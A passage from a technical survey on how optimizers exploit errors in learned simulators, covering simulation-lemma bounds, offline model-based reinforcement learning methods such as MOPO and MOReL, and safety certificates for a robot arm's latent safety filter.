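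On 50 trajectories that the model had not seen, the gap between the real and predicted distance to the goal grew as gradient descent went on. The predicted distance kept falling, but the real distance did not improve. With the cross-entropy method, there was practically no gap.

Agrawal and colleagues propose two explanations. Gradient descent may move into latent states outside the training data, where errors are large. The predicted distance may also vary erratically with the actions, because training on next-state prediction doesn't force the model to respond smoothly to small changes in its input. Their two attempted repairs suggest that the second explanation matters. In one, they ran the planner's action sequences in the physics engine and trained the model on the true results. This addressed the lack of data but did not improve gradient-based planning. In the other, they trained the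 model on small changes to states and actions, chosen to maximize its prediction error. This smoothed the model's response, and gradient descent then matched or beat the cross-entropy method across the tasks in a tenth of the time.

The comparison of gaps covers only one navigation task with a particular search budget, and a sampling planner is still subject to the optimizer's curse, so the result doesn't establish that sampling is safe. It does show that a simulator's accuracy under one planner is poor evidence of its accuracy under another. A designer who validates a filter with a sampling planner and later switches to a faster gradient-based one is using the filter under conditions the validation didn't cover.

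### How far ahead a bounded error allows planning

To rule out harmful reversals for every optimizer, the designer needs a limit on the simulator's error. The usual measure is total variation distance. For a given state and action, it is the largest difference between the simulated and real probabilities of reaching any set of next states. Let δ be the maximum of this distance over all states and actions. If δ = 0.01, the simulator's probability for any one-step event is off by at most one percentage point.

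The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, bounds the error in a policy's long-run value in terms of the simulator's one-step error, δ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the simulator predicts them exactly, the original version limits the value error for any policy to γδ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that this limit grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that count towards the total.

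Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that the original is very loose for long horizons. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.02, it allows an error of 198, although no policy can earn more than 100. The usual proof adds a fresh error of δ at every step, as if probability that has already gone astray could go astray again. Lobel and Parr track only the probability that the simulator still gets right and arrive at

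B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

In the same example, B is about 66. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) also constructs a pair of processes for which the error is exactly B, so no general bound can be smaller. The paper concludes that further improvement has to come from how designers train simulators.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues use B to show when large reversals are impossible. They call a simulator ε-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, π is better by more than ε in reality and π′ is better by more than ε in the simulator. The two gaps then add up to more than 2ε. This total can come only from the errors in the two policies' values, and each of those is at most B. If B is no larger than ε, there can be no such pair. Solving B = ε for the horizon gives the safe horizon,

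H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

For ε = 1, a reversal worth one step of full reward, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. The safe horizon is 11 steps at δ = 0.01 and about 33 steps at δ = 0.001, so a tenfold improvement in the simulator makes the horizon only about three times longer. The robot arm makes 15 decisions per second, so 33 steps last 2.2 seconds.

Beyond the safe horizon, a reversal larger than ε is possible but not inevitable. In two examples with very inaccurate simulators and γ = 0.9, Bhamidipaty and colleagues found largest reversals of 0.66 and 4.35, where the bounds were 8.79 and 8.52. The bound is calculated for the worst possible process with a given δ, so the reversals in a particular system may be much smaller.

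### The same bound for a failure probability

A certificate usually concerns the chance of failure, not total reward. Lobel and Parr's argument about values also applies to the chance of failure, and it is easier to follow in that case.

Run the simulator and the real system side by side from the same state under the same policy. At each step, their distributions over next states overlap by at least 1 − δ. It is therefore possible to link the random outcomes so that both move to the same next state with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If they are still together after one step, the same holds for the next. The probability that they stay together for T steps is at least (1 − δ)^T. As long as they do, either both have failed or neither has. The two probabilities of failure within T steps therefore differ by at most

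1 − (1 − δ)^T.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove this bound for any event that depends on a fixed number of steps and show that it can't be improved in general. Their example compares a system that never fails with one that fails with probability δ at every step. If the first is the simulator and the second is reality, the predicted risk is zero and the entire difference between the two is real risk.

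| One-step error δ | Safe horizon for ε = 1 | Failure gap, 10 steps | Failure gap, 100 steps | Failure gap, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 steps | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 33 steps | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.0001 | 101 steps | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

With δ = 0.001, a simulated failure risk of 1 percent over 100 steps certifies only that the real risk is at most 10.5 percent. To certify a limit of 5 percent, the designer would need a δ of about 0.0004. To certify the same limit for an hour of operation at 15 decisions per second (54,000 steps), the designer would need a δ below one in a million.

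The bound can be useful when the error is known. Bian and Abate test it on a small weather model in which humidity varies continuously. They divide humidity into 1,000 intervals and compute the chance of two consecutive rainy days within three days as 0.3654, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.003. The exact answer is 0.3658, well within the guarantee. They could calculate the one-step error because they had written the original model. A designer with a learned simulator can't calculate it that way, because they have no formula for the real system.

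Total variation is also a strict measure for a system that moves smoothly. Suppose the simulator predicts a single position for the gripper, and the gripper ends up a millimetre away. The simulator gave the true position zero probability, so δ is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. For such systems, the designer can measure error as a distance and limit how much the dynamics stretch distances. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such a bound, in which errors compound at a rate K, the largest factor by which one step of the learned dynamics can stretch the distance between two states.

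Suppose each step adds an error of up to 1 millimetre, and the dynamics can stretch existing errors by a factor of up to K per step. If K is 0.9, the total error never exceeds 10 millimetres. After 50 steps, it can reach 50 millimetres if K is 1, and more than a metre if K is 1.1. According to the survey, the resulting bound on value is finite only if γK is below 1, so for γ = 0.99 the dynamics can stretch distances by no more than about 1 percent per step. Contact and spilling can easily break that condition, because a tiny difference in grip may decide whether a sweet falls.

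Both kinds of bound also assume that the simulator's state contains everything that affects failure. Mootz and colleagues constructed a hidden coordinate that grows without ever influencing the latent state. A bound on latent prediction error, however small, would not limit its growth.

### Why an average error gives no such protection

The bounds above hold for every optimizer, however thoroughly it searches, because they hold for every state and action. The designer fixes δ before the search begins, and the error at each step of the resulting policy is at most δ. Lobel and Parr apply the same reasoning to the policy with the highest value in the simulator. Its simulated value is at least as high as that of the truly best policy, and each of those two simulated values is wrong by at most B. The selected policy's real value is therefore at most 2B below that of the truly best policy.

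If two policies have the same simulated risk, the search can still choose the one for which the simulator is as wrong as δ permits. In the earlier example, the designer therefore has to plan for a real risk of 10.5 percent and can't assume it will be near the simulated 1 percent.

Designers rarely have such a δ. They usually have a test error averaged over recorded data, and an average of 0.001 doesn't imply a maximum of 0.001. A simulator that is exact in 99.9 percent of recorded situations and completely wrong in the rest has an average error of 0.001, but a policy that goes straight to one of the bad situations may fail in every run with a predicted risk of zero. The gap between predicted and actual risk could then be 100 percentage points, not 9.5. Situations missing from the data are worse still, because the average doesn't include them at all. The false twist that rescues the sweets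 could be one of them.

Average error can support a guarantee if the average is over the right situations. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a version of the simulation lemma for average error on the data, but it requires an extra term for the difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses a version that averages over the states and actions the evaluated policy visits in the simulator. This version doesn't require the extra term, but the average changes whenever the policy does.

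Over T steps, the gap in failure probability between the simulator and reality is at most T times the average one-step error along the policy's own rollouts. Suppose the error averages 0.001 on the data, and the new policy visits each situation at most five times as often as the data did. Its average error is then at most 0.005, so the gap over 100 steps is at most 50 percent. If the policy can visit situations up to ten times as often, the bound rises to 100 percent, which is uninformative. Optimization tends to increase this factor because it concentrates the policy on whatever scores best, and the factor is infinite if the policy reaches a situation with no data.

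Training a simulator to a lower average error doesn't necessarily help the policy that uses it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cites a 2020 finding by Lambert and colleagues that fitting the data and earning reward are separate objectives. A model can predict the recorded transitions better and still lead to a worse policy, because the improvement may be in situations that don't affect the choice of action.

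Huang and colleagues showed that away from the data, a certificate needs a limit on how fast the error can grow. *Certified World Models* (Wang, 2026) calculates how far the certificate extends under such a limit. If the error grows by at most L per unit of distance from the data, and the tolerance is ε, the certificate covers only situations within ε/L of the data. For example, if the error can grow by half a centimetre for each centimetre the gripper moves from recorded positions, a tolerance of one centimetre extends the certificate two centimetres beyond those positions.

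If the real dynamics are the same in every orientation and the designer builds that symmetry into the model, the model's prediction error is also the same in every orientation. Wang shows that checking the basic symmetries is enough, because every combination of them inherits the property. In one test, six checks covered 64 combinations. The error can still be large, however, and the guarantee fails if the real system breaks the symmetry, as a sloping table would.

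Without such structure, the designer has to keep the optimizer close to the data or find another way to limit the simulator's error where the optimizer goes. The pessimistic penalties used in offline reinforcement learning are meant to do this by subtracting an estimate of that error from the predicted reward. The bounds in this section apply to that approach only if the estimate is at least as large as the true error wherever the optimizer can go.

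## What does offline reinforcement learning show about exploitation, and what can be mistaken for it?

Researchers in offline model-based reinforcement learning have optimized policies against learned simulators for years. Many failures on their main benchmark have a cause that appears even when the simulator is perfect, although researchers usually blame model exploitation when a policy fails.

### The standard procedure

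The procedure starts from a fixed dataset of states, actions, rewards and next states. The designer trains an ensemble of simulators on it, often seven networks with different random starting weights, and uses the best five for predictions. The algorithm then picks states from the dataset, runs the current policy in the simulator for k steps from each, and stores the predicted transitions. It trains the policy on a mix of predicted and recorded transitions, then repeats the rollouts and training with the updated policy.

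As in the robot arm's safety filter, a critic and an actor learn from this mix. Here the critic Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted reward that follows action a in state s. Each update moves the estimate towards a target,

r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)),

which is the reward for one step plus the critic's own estimate of everything afterwards, with the actor π choosing the next action. Using an estimate inside the target is called bootstrapping.

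Designers keep k small because simulator errors accumulate over a rollout. In the usual locomotion tasks, an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, while k is typically between 1 and 5. Most methods also subtract a penalty from the reward where the simulator seems unreliable. Without the penalty, the procedure often produces poor policies, commonly explained as the result of the policy exploiting the simulator. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026), for example, attributes the loss of performance to "inevitable model errors".

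### Two errors with one symptom

Exploitation should show itself as a predicted return far above the real one. But "predicted return" can mean either the total reward in a complete simulated run, J_sim, or the critic's estimate, Q. If J_real is the return in reality, the gap has two parts:

Q − J_real = (Q − J_sim) + (J_sim − J_real).

The gap between the critic's prediction and the real return is the sum of value error (Q − J_sim), which is the critic's error in predicting the simulated return, and model error (J_sim − J_real), which is the difference between the simulated and real returns. If the critic predicts 900, a full simulated run returns 310 and a real run returns 300, then 590 of the total gap of 600 is value error, and a perfect simulator would remove only 10.

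An error counts as exploited, in the sense used here, only if it is an error in the model and the search selected the policy because of it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation by comparing the true values of policies under two sets of dynamics, so a critic's mistakes don't count.

Published measurements often combine world-model error with value error. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) found a pronounced gap between estimated and true returns for agents trained offline in a world model, and interpreted it as a mismatch between imagined and real rollouts. But the estimates came from the critic, so the gap also includes value error. In one task, which involved making a four-legged robot run using camera images as input, the overestimate seemed to do little harm. The paper also questions whether value error is the right measure of the mismatch.

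### Replaying simulated steps in a physics engine

In an early study, *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) measured model error without relying on the critic. They used two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper, with the MuJoCo physics engine standing in for reality. After training policies without a penalty for 500 iterations from four random starting points, they compared each policy's return in the learned simulator with its return in MuJoCo. They called a policy exploitative if its return was much higher in the learned simulator.

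They then recorded simulated trajectories from the five most exploitative policies. For every step, they loaded the simulated state and action into MuJoCo and compared the resulting next state with the learned simulator's prediction. Because MuJoCo restarts from the simulated state each time, this measures the new error at each step and excludes drift from earlier steps. Some simulated states may be physically impossible, but MuJoCo could process nearly all of them after the researchers clipped extreme values.

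Across 30,000 trajectories, the median error generally grew with the number of steps. The exception was HalfCheetah with a mixture of medium and expert data, where Lu and colleagues suspect that the policy failed to exploit the simulator. Within individual trajectories, errors came in spikes rather than rising smoothly like the median, and the simulator often returned to accurate predictions after a spike.

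Distance from the training data did not reliably predict these errors. In one Hopper trajectory, the simulator mispredicted transitions that closely resembled its training data, and elsewhere it correctly predicted transitions that did not. A large error close to the data is a particular problem for a certificate that assumes a limit on how fast error grows with distance, because the limit has to be high enough to allow for that error, and a higher limit shrinks the region the certificate can certify.

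Lu and colleagues deliberately selected the worst policies, so their experiment shows what exploited errors look like but not how common they are. It also doesn't show why the policies went where the errors were. The policies learned from a bootstrapped critic, and a mistaken critic can lead a policy into a badly modeled region even if the simulator predicts no unusual reward there.

### Later measurements

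In newer studies, the gap between predicted and actual returns ranges from small to large, depending on the simulator and the task. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found small differences on Acrobot Swingup, in which a controller swings a two-link pendulum upright, in tests with three training seeds and ten episodes each. The paper suggests that a short prediction horizon and replanning at every step left little room for exploitation.

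*GroundedDream* (2026) tested several versions of a robot policy inside video world models and in a conventional simulator, from matching starting conditions. Two of the world models consistently overestimated success, most of all for the weaker policies. The test counted successes in complete runs, so no critic contributed to the gap. It did not optimize the policies against the world models, so the overestimate is model error, not exploitation. A world model trained mainly on successful demonstrations can still overpredict success when a policy departs from them. An optimizer could exploit this error, because it makes a weak policy look almost as good as a strong one.

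Sparse data can make simulators much less accurate. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) trained maze simulators on 500 recorded transitions per ensemble member, and these predicted only 84 to 88 percent of transitions correctly. At 88 percent, if errors were independent, a ten-step path would be entirely correct about 28 percent of the time. In the paper's example, a simulated path passes through a wall and reaches the goal in three steps, while the real route takes seven, so a search for the shortest path would choose the impossible one. The experiments measured the simulators' accuracy, but not how far a trained policy exploited their errors.

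### A perfect simulator that still fails

If model errors were the only problem, a perfect simulator would solve it. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned simulator with the true dynamics and leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged. A perfect simulator has no uncertainty to penalize, so the penalty is zero and methods that differ only in their penalties become identical. One set of runs therefore covers them all.

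The table gives normalized scores on the D4RL benchmark, where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. The first column of scores is for MOBILE, a leading penalty-based method at the time. The last is for RAVL, which Sims and colleagues propose. RAVL trains several critics and uses their lowest estimate in the target.

| Robot and dataset | Learned simulator, with penalty | True dynamics, penalty zero | True dynamics, lowest of several critics |
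|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |
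| Average | 96.7 | 38.5 | 96.0 |

On Hopper and Walker2d, five of the six scores fell by 84 to 96 percent. HalfCheetah scores fell much less, and the score on its mixed dataset did not fall, so the paper's phrase "completely fail" fits only some of the tasks.

The experiment changes two things at once, because making the simulator perfect also switches off the penalty. It shows that the penalty had been preventing a failure unrelated to simulator errors, but errors in the learned simulator may also have caused harm.

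### States that nobody updates

Sims and colleagues trace this failure to the short rollouts. For example, if every rollout in a corridor starts at position 0 and moves forward one position per step for two steps, position 2 appears only at the end of a rollout. The critic uses its estimate for position 2 in the target for position 1, but no stored transition starts at position 2, so no update corrects that estimate.

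Suppose the network assigns position 2 a value of 50 when its true value is zero. With γ = 0.99 and no rewards along the way, the error passes back as 49.5 at position 1 and 49 at position 0. The actor then learns to head for position 2. Generating more rollouts doesn't help, because none reaches position 2 early enough to include an action there. Sims and colleagues call such positions edge-of-reach states, meaning that some policy can reach them at step k but no policy can reach them sooner.

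If the critic were a table with one entry per position, the error would stay at 50. But a neural network generalizes, so raising its estimate for position 1 tends to raise its estimate for position 2, which in turn raises the target for position 1. If the network always rated position 2 five percent above position 1, each update would multiply the estimate by about 1.04, and after about 600 updates it would be ten billion times larger.

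Sims and colleagues confirmed the cause in a small experiment. A point moved on a plane, and its next position was its current position plus the action. Rollouts lasted 10 steps instead of the full 30. Performance improved at first, but after about 25 rounds of training the policy began to head toward places where the critic's values were untrained. After about 160 rounds it was reaching edge-of-reach states, and performance collapsed. The final policy ignored the reward. When the researchers supplied the correct values for edge-of-reach states alone, the policy succeeded, although this changed the values of only 0.4 percent of the states seen in training. The simulator was exact in both cases, so model exploitation can't explain the difference.

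### What the size of the error rules out

The same thing seems to happen with learned simulators. Without a penalty, the critic's estimates on the Walker2d medium-expert dataset rose past 10¹⁰. A policy that earns a reward R at every step has a discounted total of R/(1 − γ), which is 100R for γ = 0.99, so an estimate of 10¹⁰ would be correct only if rewards in the simulator were about 10⁸ per step.

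The sampled rewards stayed below 10 and on average were no higher than the true ones, at 4.89 in the simulator against 5.01 in reality on HalfCheetah, 2.37 against 2.44 on Hopper, and 3.96 in both on Walker2d. Even a reward of 10 at every step would give a value of only 1,000, so inflated simulated rewards can't account for the explosion in values.

This argument rules out exploitation as the cause of the explosion, but exploitation could still have caused a smaller error alongside it. A certificate that predicts a 4 percent failure risk when the true risk is 8 percent is useless for a limit of 5 percent. An error of that size would go unnoticed next to a critic that is wrong by a factor of ten million.

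Sims and colleagues also point out that simulators for these benchmarks are unusually accurate, so the edge-of-reach problem dominates. On three datasets, the correlation between a standard uncertainty penalty and the disagreement among the critics in their method was between 0.27 and 0.49. Penalties therefore discourage many edge-of-reach states by accident, but the overlap is only partial. For tasks with camera images, Sims and colleagues kept an uncertainty penalty alongside their several critics because it improved performance. We would expect this if model error matters more when a simulator has to predict latent states.

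### Longer rollouts in imperfect simulators

Rollout length can be used to compare the two explanations in learned simulators. Longer rollouts should do more harm if model error is the main problem, because errors accumulate, but should help if the main problem is untrained end states, because the critic's estimate at the end counts for less. Over H steps, the target is the sum of H discounted simulated rewards plus γᴴ times that estimate. With γ = 0.99, the estimate's weight is 95 percent after five steps, 53 percent after 64 and 0.6 percent after 512.

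In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) trained policies on an ensemble of 100 simulators without any penalty. They stopped a rollout when ensemble disagreement exceeded a threshold taken from the dataset. With the threshold at the highest disagreement in the data, many rollouts ran for 64 to 512 steps, and the average score on 12 locomotion datasets was 80.1. Lowering the threshold to the 99.9th, 99th and 90th percentiles shortened the rollouts and reduced the average to 69.6, 45.1 and 22.5. At the 90th percentile, scores were close to zero on 16 of the datasets in the wider study, and the critics' estimates far exceeded the policies' actual performance.

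The shortest rollouts were also restricted to the predictions on which the ensemble agreed best, so they should have contained the least model error, yet they produced the worst policies. This supports the edge-of-reach explanation for learned, imperfect simulators, the setting that matters in practice. Lu and colleagues had seen a hint of this in 2021, when they raised the average score by 43 percent by using rollouts of 20 steps instead of at most five and tuning the penalty automatically. Because they changed both, their result couldn't isolate the effect of length.

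Model error persisted in the newer experiments. The simulators needed layer normalization, a rescaling of their internal features that limits how far a predicted state can move in one step. Without it, predictions on one HalfCheetah dataset diverged after about 10 steps. On the Hopper medium dataset, adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, but a penalty can suppress both kinds of error, so we can't tell from the gain which kind had lowered the score. Ni and colleagues also chose some settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment, which is common on these benchmarks but impossible for a designer with only offline data.

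### How much of the record is exploitation?

Value error explains the exploding critics and most of the collapses on Hopper and Walker2d better than exploitation does. Therefore, neither a poor score without a penalty nor a better score with one is evidence of exploitation.

Good evidence of exploitation comes from directly comparing simulated and real outcomes for behaviour that a search has selected. Lu and colleagues' policy replays provide such evidence, although a faulty critic may have helped select the policies. The gap that Agrawal and colleagues found with their gradient-based planner is cleaner evidence, because that planner had no critic.

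So exploitation does happen, but the offline benchmarks contain much less evidence of it than their literature suggests. They also can't show that it is rare, because their simulators predict the joint positions and velocities of a few simple robots from a large amount of data. That is far easier than predicting from camera images when a sweet will fall out of a bag. Separating the two errors exactly would require Q, J_sim and J_real for the same policies over full-length runs.

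### Untrained states in a safety certificate

The critic in a latent safety filter also learns from simulated transitions, so value error could affect the filter's certificate. The argument that follows is deduced from the safety Bellman equation rather than taken from reported experiments.

In that equation, the target is a weighted average of the state's own margin l(z) and the smaller of l(z) and the best next value, so it can't exceed l(z). Even if an untrained end state had a value of 10¹⁰, the target for the state before it would be at most that state's own margin, so the runaway growth seen in the reward-based critics can't occur here.

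An untrained state can still make a dangerous one look safe. Take the four-state example of the bag again, with γ = 0.9 and a correct simulator. Suppose every rollout starts from Flat and lasts two steps, so that Sliding appears only as an end state. Its correct value is −0.8, but no update ever sets it. If the untrained network happens to give it a value of 1, then

V(Lifted) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × min{1, 1} = 1,

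although the correct value is −0.62. The false twist in the earlier example produced exactly the same wrong values, and here every prediction of the simulator is right. The filter would let the arm lift the bag.

In the corridor, the wrong value shrank slightly with each step back from the untrained state. Here the wrong value of 1 passes back unchanged, because every state that does not yet look like a failure has a margin of 1. The cap also makes failed training harder to notice, because an engineer would recognize a critic value of 10¹⁰ as a failure, but a wrong value of 1 looks the same as a correct one.

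Since a correct value never exceeds the margin, the designer can cap each end state's value at its margin. This catches an end state in which sweets are already on the table, but not Sliding, whose margin is 1. Treating every end state as a failure would block the lift, but it would also reject any safe state from which every path runs to the end of the rollout. Recordings of real spills help more because they let rollouts start from Sliding, and the critic updates the value of every state from which a rollout starts.

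The designer can look for this kind of error without using the real arm, by starting the fallback policy in the simulator from states that the certificate rates as safe and letting each run continue well beyond the training length. If sweets spill during a run, the filter can't guarantee safety even in its own simulator. A single run from Lifted would expose the untrained value. The false twist would pass this test, because the simulator would show the sweets sliding back into the bag. To detect that error, the designer needs a trial on the real arm or a reliable estimate of where the simulator is wrong.

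## Do pessimistic penalties preserve the guarantee?

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) proved in *MOPO* that subtracting a large enough pessimistic penalty from the simulated return gives a guaranteed minimum for the real return. The guarantee survives optimization, but only if the estimate of the simulator's error is never too small.

### From penalty to lower bound

MOPO (Model-based Offline Policy Optimization) replaces the reward r(s, a) with

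r(s, a) − λ u(s, a).

Here u(s, a) estimates the simulator's one-step error after action a in state s, and λ sets how heavily the penalty weighs that error. The algorithm then trains a policy in the simulator on the penalized reward.

The proof replaces real transitions with simulated ones, one at a time. Let W_j be the expected return of a run whose first j transitions come from the simulator and the rest from the real system. W_0 is the real return, J_real, and W_j approaches the simulated return, J_sim, as j grows. W_j and W_(j+1) differ only in whether transition j+1 is real or simulated. All later transitions are real in both cases, so the two returns can differ only if the real and simulated next states lead to different later rewards in the real system.

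If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total future reward lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). A one-step error of u, measured as total variation distance, can therefore change its expected value by at most u/(1 − γ). Adding up the discounted changes over all steps gives

J_real(π) ≥ J_sim(π) − λ U(π), with λ = γ/(1 − γ),

where U(π) is the expected discounted total of u along the policy's simulated rollouts. The right-hand side is the penalized return, which is what MOPO maximizes.

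This lower bound is itself a certificate. The same steps give one for the chance of failure within T steps. That chance lies between 0 and 1, so the factor 1/(1 − γ) disappears:

real risk ≤ simulated risk + expected total of u over the T steps.

Like the earlier bounds, both inequalities hold for every policy at once, so optimization doesn't weaken them. Yu and colleagues also show that the selected policy's real return is at most 2λU(π) below that of any other policy π. U should be small for the policy that collected the data, so the selected policy should do about as well as that policy or better.

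All of this assumes that u(s, a) is at least as large as the true error for every state and action, and that the reward is correct. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that MOPO and a similar method, MOReL, assume the reward function is known. In the bag task, a learned classifier labels spills, so u would also have to account for the classifier's mistakes.

### One error estimate that is too small

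Suppose the robot arm has three plans for moving the open bag of sweets across a table. It can drag the bag, lift it by the open end, or lift it by the closed end and finish with the twist that prevents a spill only in the simulator. The risk table lists each plan's certified risk, which is its simulated risk plus its total u.

| Plan | Simulated risk | Total u | Certified risk | Real risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
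| Drag the bag | 4% | 1% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Lift by the open end | 3% | 6% | 9% | 6% |
| Lift by the closed end, then twist | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without the penalty, the optimizer chooses the twist, which always spills the sweets. The penalty stops this exploitation. The optimizer drags the bag instead, and the certificate is correct because the real risk is below the certified 5 percent.

If u for the twist is 1 percent instead of 100, perhaps because the error estimate relies on the same mistaken assumption as the simulator, the twist's certified risk falls to 1 percent. That is the lowest of the three, so the optimizer chooses the twist again. A larger λ doesn't help, because the penalized score is λ percent for the twist and 4 + λ percent for dragging, so the twist has the lower score at any λ.

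If u is too large for a plan, the arm may miss a good option, but if u is too small for even one plan, the optimizer may choose that plan, and the certificate is then false. The penalty therefore shifts optimization pressure from plans where the simulator is wrong to plans where it is wrong by more than u.

### The estimate that MOPO actually uses

Nobody has a u that is known to cover every error of a learned simulator. In the experiments, each network in the ensemble predicts an average next state and a spread around it, and u is the largest predicted spread. Yu and colleagues say that this estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees". (*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual choice today as ensemble disagreement, which the original paper tested as a variant.)

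They also tune λ instead of using the value from the proof, which is 99 for γ = 0.99. At that value, an error of one percentage point subtracts 0.99 from the reward, almost the most a step can earn. A smaller λ usually allows more useful behaviour, but the lower bound then holds only if u exceeds the true error by enough to compensate.

The penalty mattered most when the task differed from the recorded one. Yu and colleagues trained policies to make a simulated HalfCheetah robot jump, using data recorded while it was learning to run. The average return was 4,017 with the penalty and −981 without it. When a four-legged robot had to run at 30 degrees to its recorded direction, the average return was 2,531 with the penalty and 19 without it. The penalty made no difference on a standard HalfCheetah dataset. The experiments with true dynamics showed that a penalty can also suppress errors in the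 critic, so these gains don't measure exploitation alone.

Yu and colleagues also ran the jumping task with the simulator's true error as the penalty and got a return of 3,819, slightly lower than with the heuristic. They take this as a sign that their uncertainty estimate works well. It does for earning reward, which only requires u to keep the optimizer away from the most damaging errors. But a certificate requires u to be large enough everywhere the optimizer can go, which a high return doesn't test.

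MOPO's results sometimes fall well short of the theory. On the Hopper medium-expert dataset, half of which comes from a fully trained policy, simple imitation scored 111.9 and MOPO scored 23.7. MOPO should have come close to the imitation score if u had been valid and small on the imitated behaviour and training had found the best penalized policy. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) states more generally that MOPO should in theory improve safely on the recorded policy but often fails to match expert behaviour in the data.

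### A boundary instead of a price

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020), published at almost the same time as MOPO, divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the designer can guarantee that the simulator's one-step error there is at most α. When a simulated run reaches an unknown pair, it moves to a state called HALT, where it stays permanently and receives a large negative reward at every step.

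For a safety certificate, we can count HALT as a failure. The earlier side-by-side argument still works on known pairs, where the real and simulated runs separate with a probability of at most α per step. If they reach an unknown pair together, the simulated run fails immediately, whatever happens in reality. The real risk over T steps is therefore at most

risk in the modified simulator + 1 − (1 − α)^T.

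The allowance for model error is the same as for a simulator whose error is at most α everywhere, but this simulator can be arbitrarily wrong on unknown pairs. The designer still has to be right about which pairs are known.

Kidambi and colleagues prove the corresponding result for total reward, with a looser allowance. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the discount factor γ is 0.99 and α = 0.001, the value in the modified simulator can exceed the real value by up to 19.8, on a scale from −100 to 100. Discounting also gives a loss 500 steps ahead less than 1 percent of the weight of an immediate one, so the version for failure probabilities is better suited to a designer who cares equally about early and late failures.

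HALT has to be worse than any other outcome the policy could reach. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar construction but ends the run with a reward of zero. That works as a penalty when the policy earns positive rewards. But if the only rewards are penalties for spills, ending the run at zero is the best possible outcome, and optimization would push the policy toward the unknown pairs.

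In practice, Kidambi and colleagues train four simulators and call a state-action pair unknown if any two of them disagree by more than a tuned threshold. On simulated walking and running robots, the value in the modified simulator tracked the real return during training and never substantially exceeded it. Without the safeguard, real performance often fell after a few hundred training steps. The match between value and return is better evidence for a working lower bound than a benchmark score, because it compares the pessimistic prediction with the outcome. But it covers only average returns on a few robots, and averages can match even when the simulator fails to predict a rare failure.

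### Pessimism without an error estimate

Some methods avoid computing u explicitly. *COMBO* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) reports that uncertainty estimates for neural networks can be inaccurate and lead to poor policies. COMBO instead trains the critic on both recorded and simulated transitions, and lowers its value estimates for simulated state-action pairs outside the data. This reduces the policy's incentive to visit those pairs, even if the simulator predicts a high reward.

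RAMBO (Rigter et al., 2022) makes the simulator itself pessimistic. Training alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the simulator so that the policy does worse, but the simulator must still fit the recorded data. If the recordings don't include the twist, the adjusted simulator can predict that the twist spills the sweets and still fit the data. The method can miss the danger if its network can't represent the real spill, or if training doesn't find the harmful adjustment.

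None of the three methods, COMBO, RAMBO and MOPO, has a clear advantage in average return. Ni and colleagues list average scores of 66.8, 68.9 and 70.3 respectively on the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets.

### What partial data can support

A dataset rarely covers everything a policy could do. In *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, Uehara and Sun (2021) ask what pessimism can guarantee when the data cover only some policies. Their algorithm keeps every candidate simulator that fits the data well enough. It scores each policy π by its lowest value across these simulators, V_low(π), and selects the policy π̂ with the highest score.

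If the real system is among the remaining candidates, V_low can't exceed the real value V for any policy. Take any comparison policy π*. Then

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ V(π*) − V_low(π̂) ≤ V(π*) − V_low(π*).

The first step uses the lower bound for π̂, and the second uses the fact that π̂ has the highest score. The final expression involves only the comparison policy π*, so the data have to be good enough to evaluate π*, but not every policy the optimizer might consider.

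The remaining gap shrinks in proportion to √(C/n), where n is the number of recorded transitions and C measures how poorly the data cover π*. C is at most the largest ratio of how often π* visits a situation to how often that situation appears in the data. If C is 100 instead of 1, the designer needs 100 times as much data for the same guarantee. If π* depends on something absent from the data, the guarantee may not limit the gap at all.

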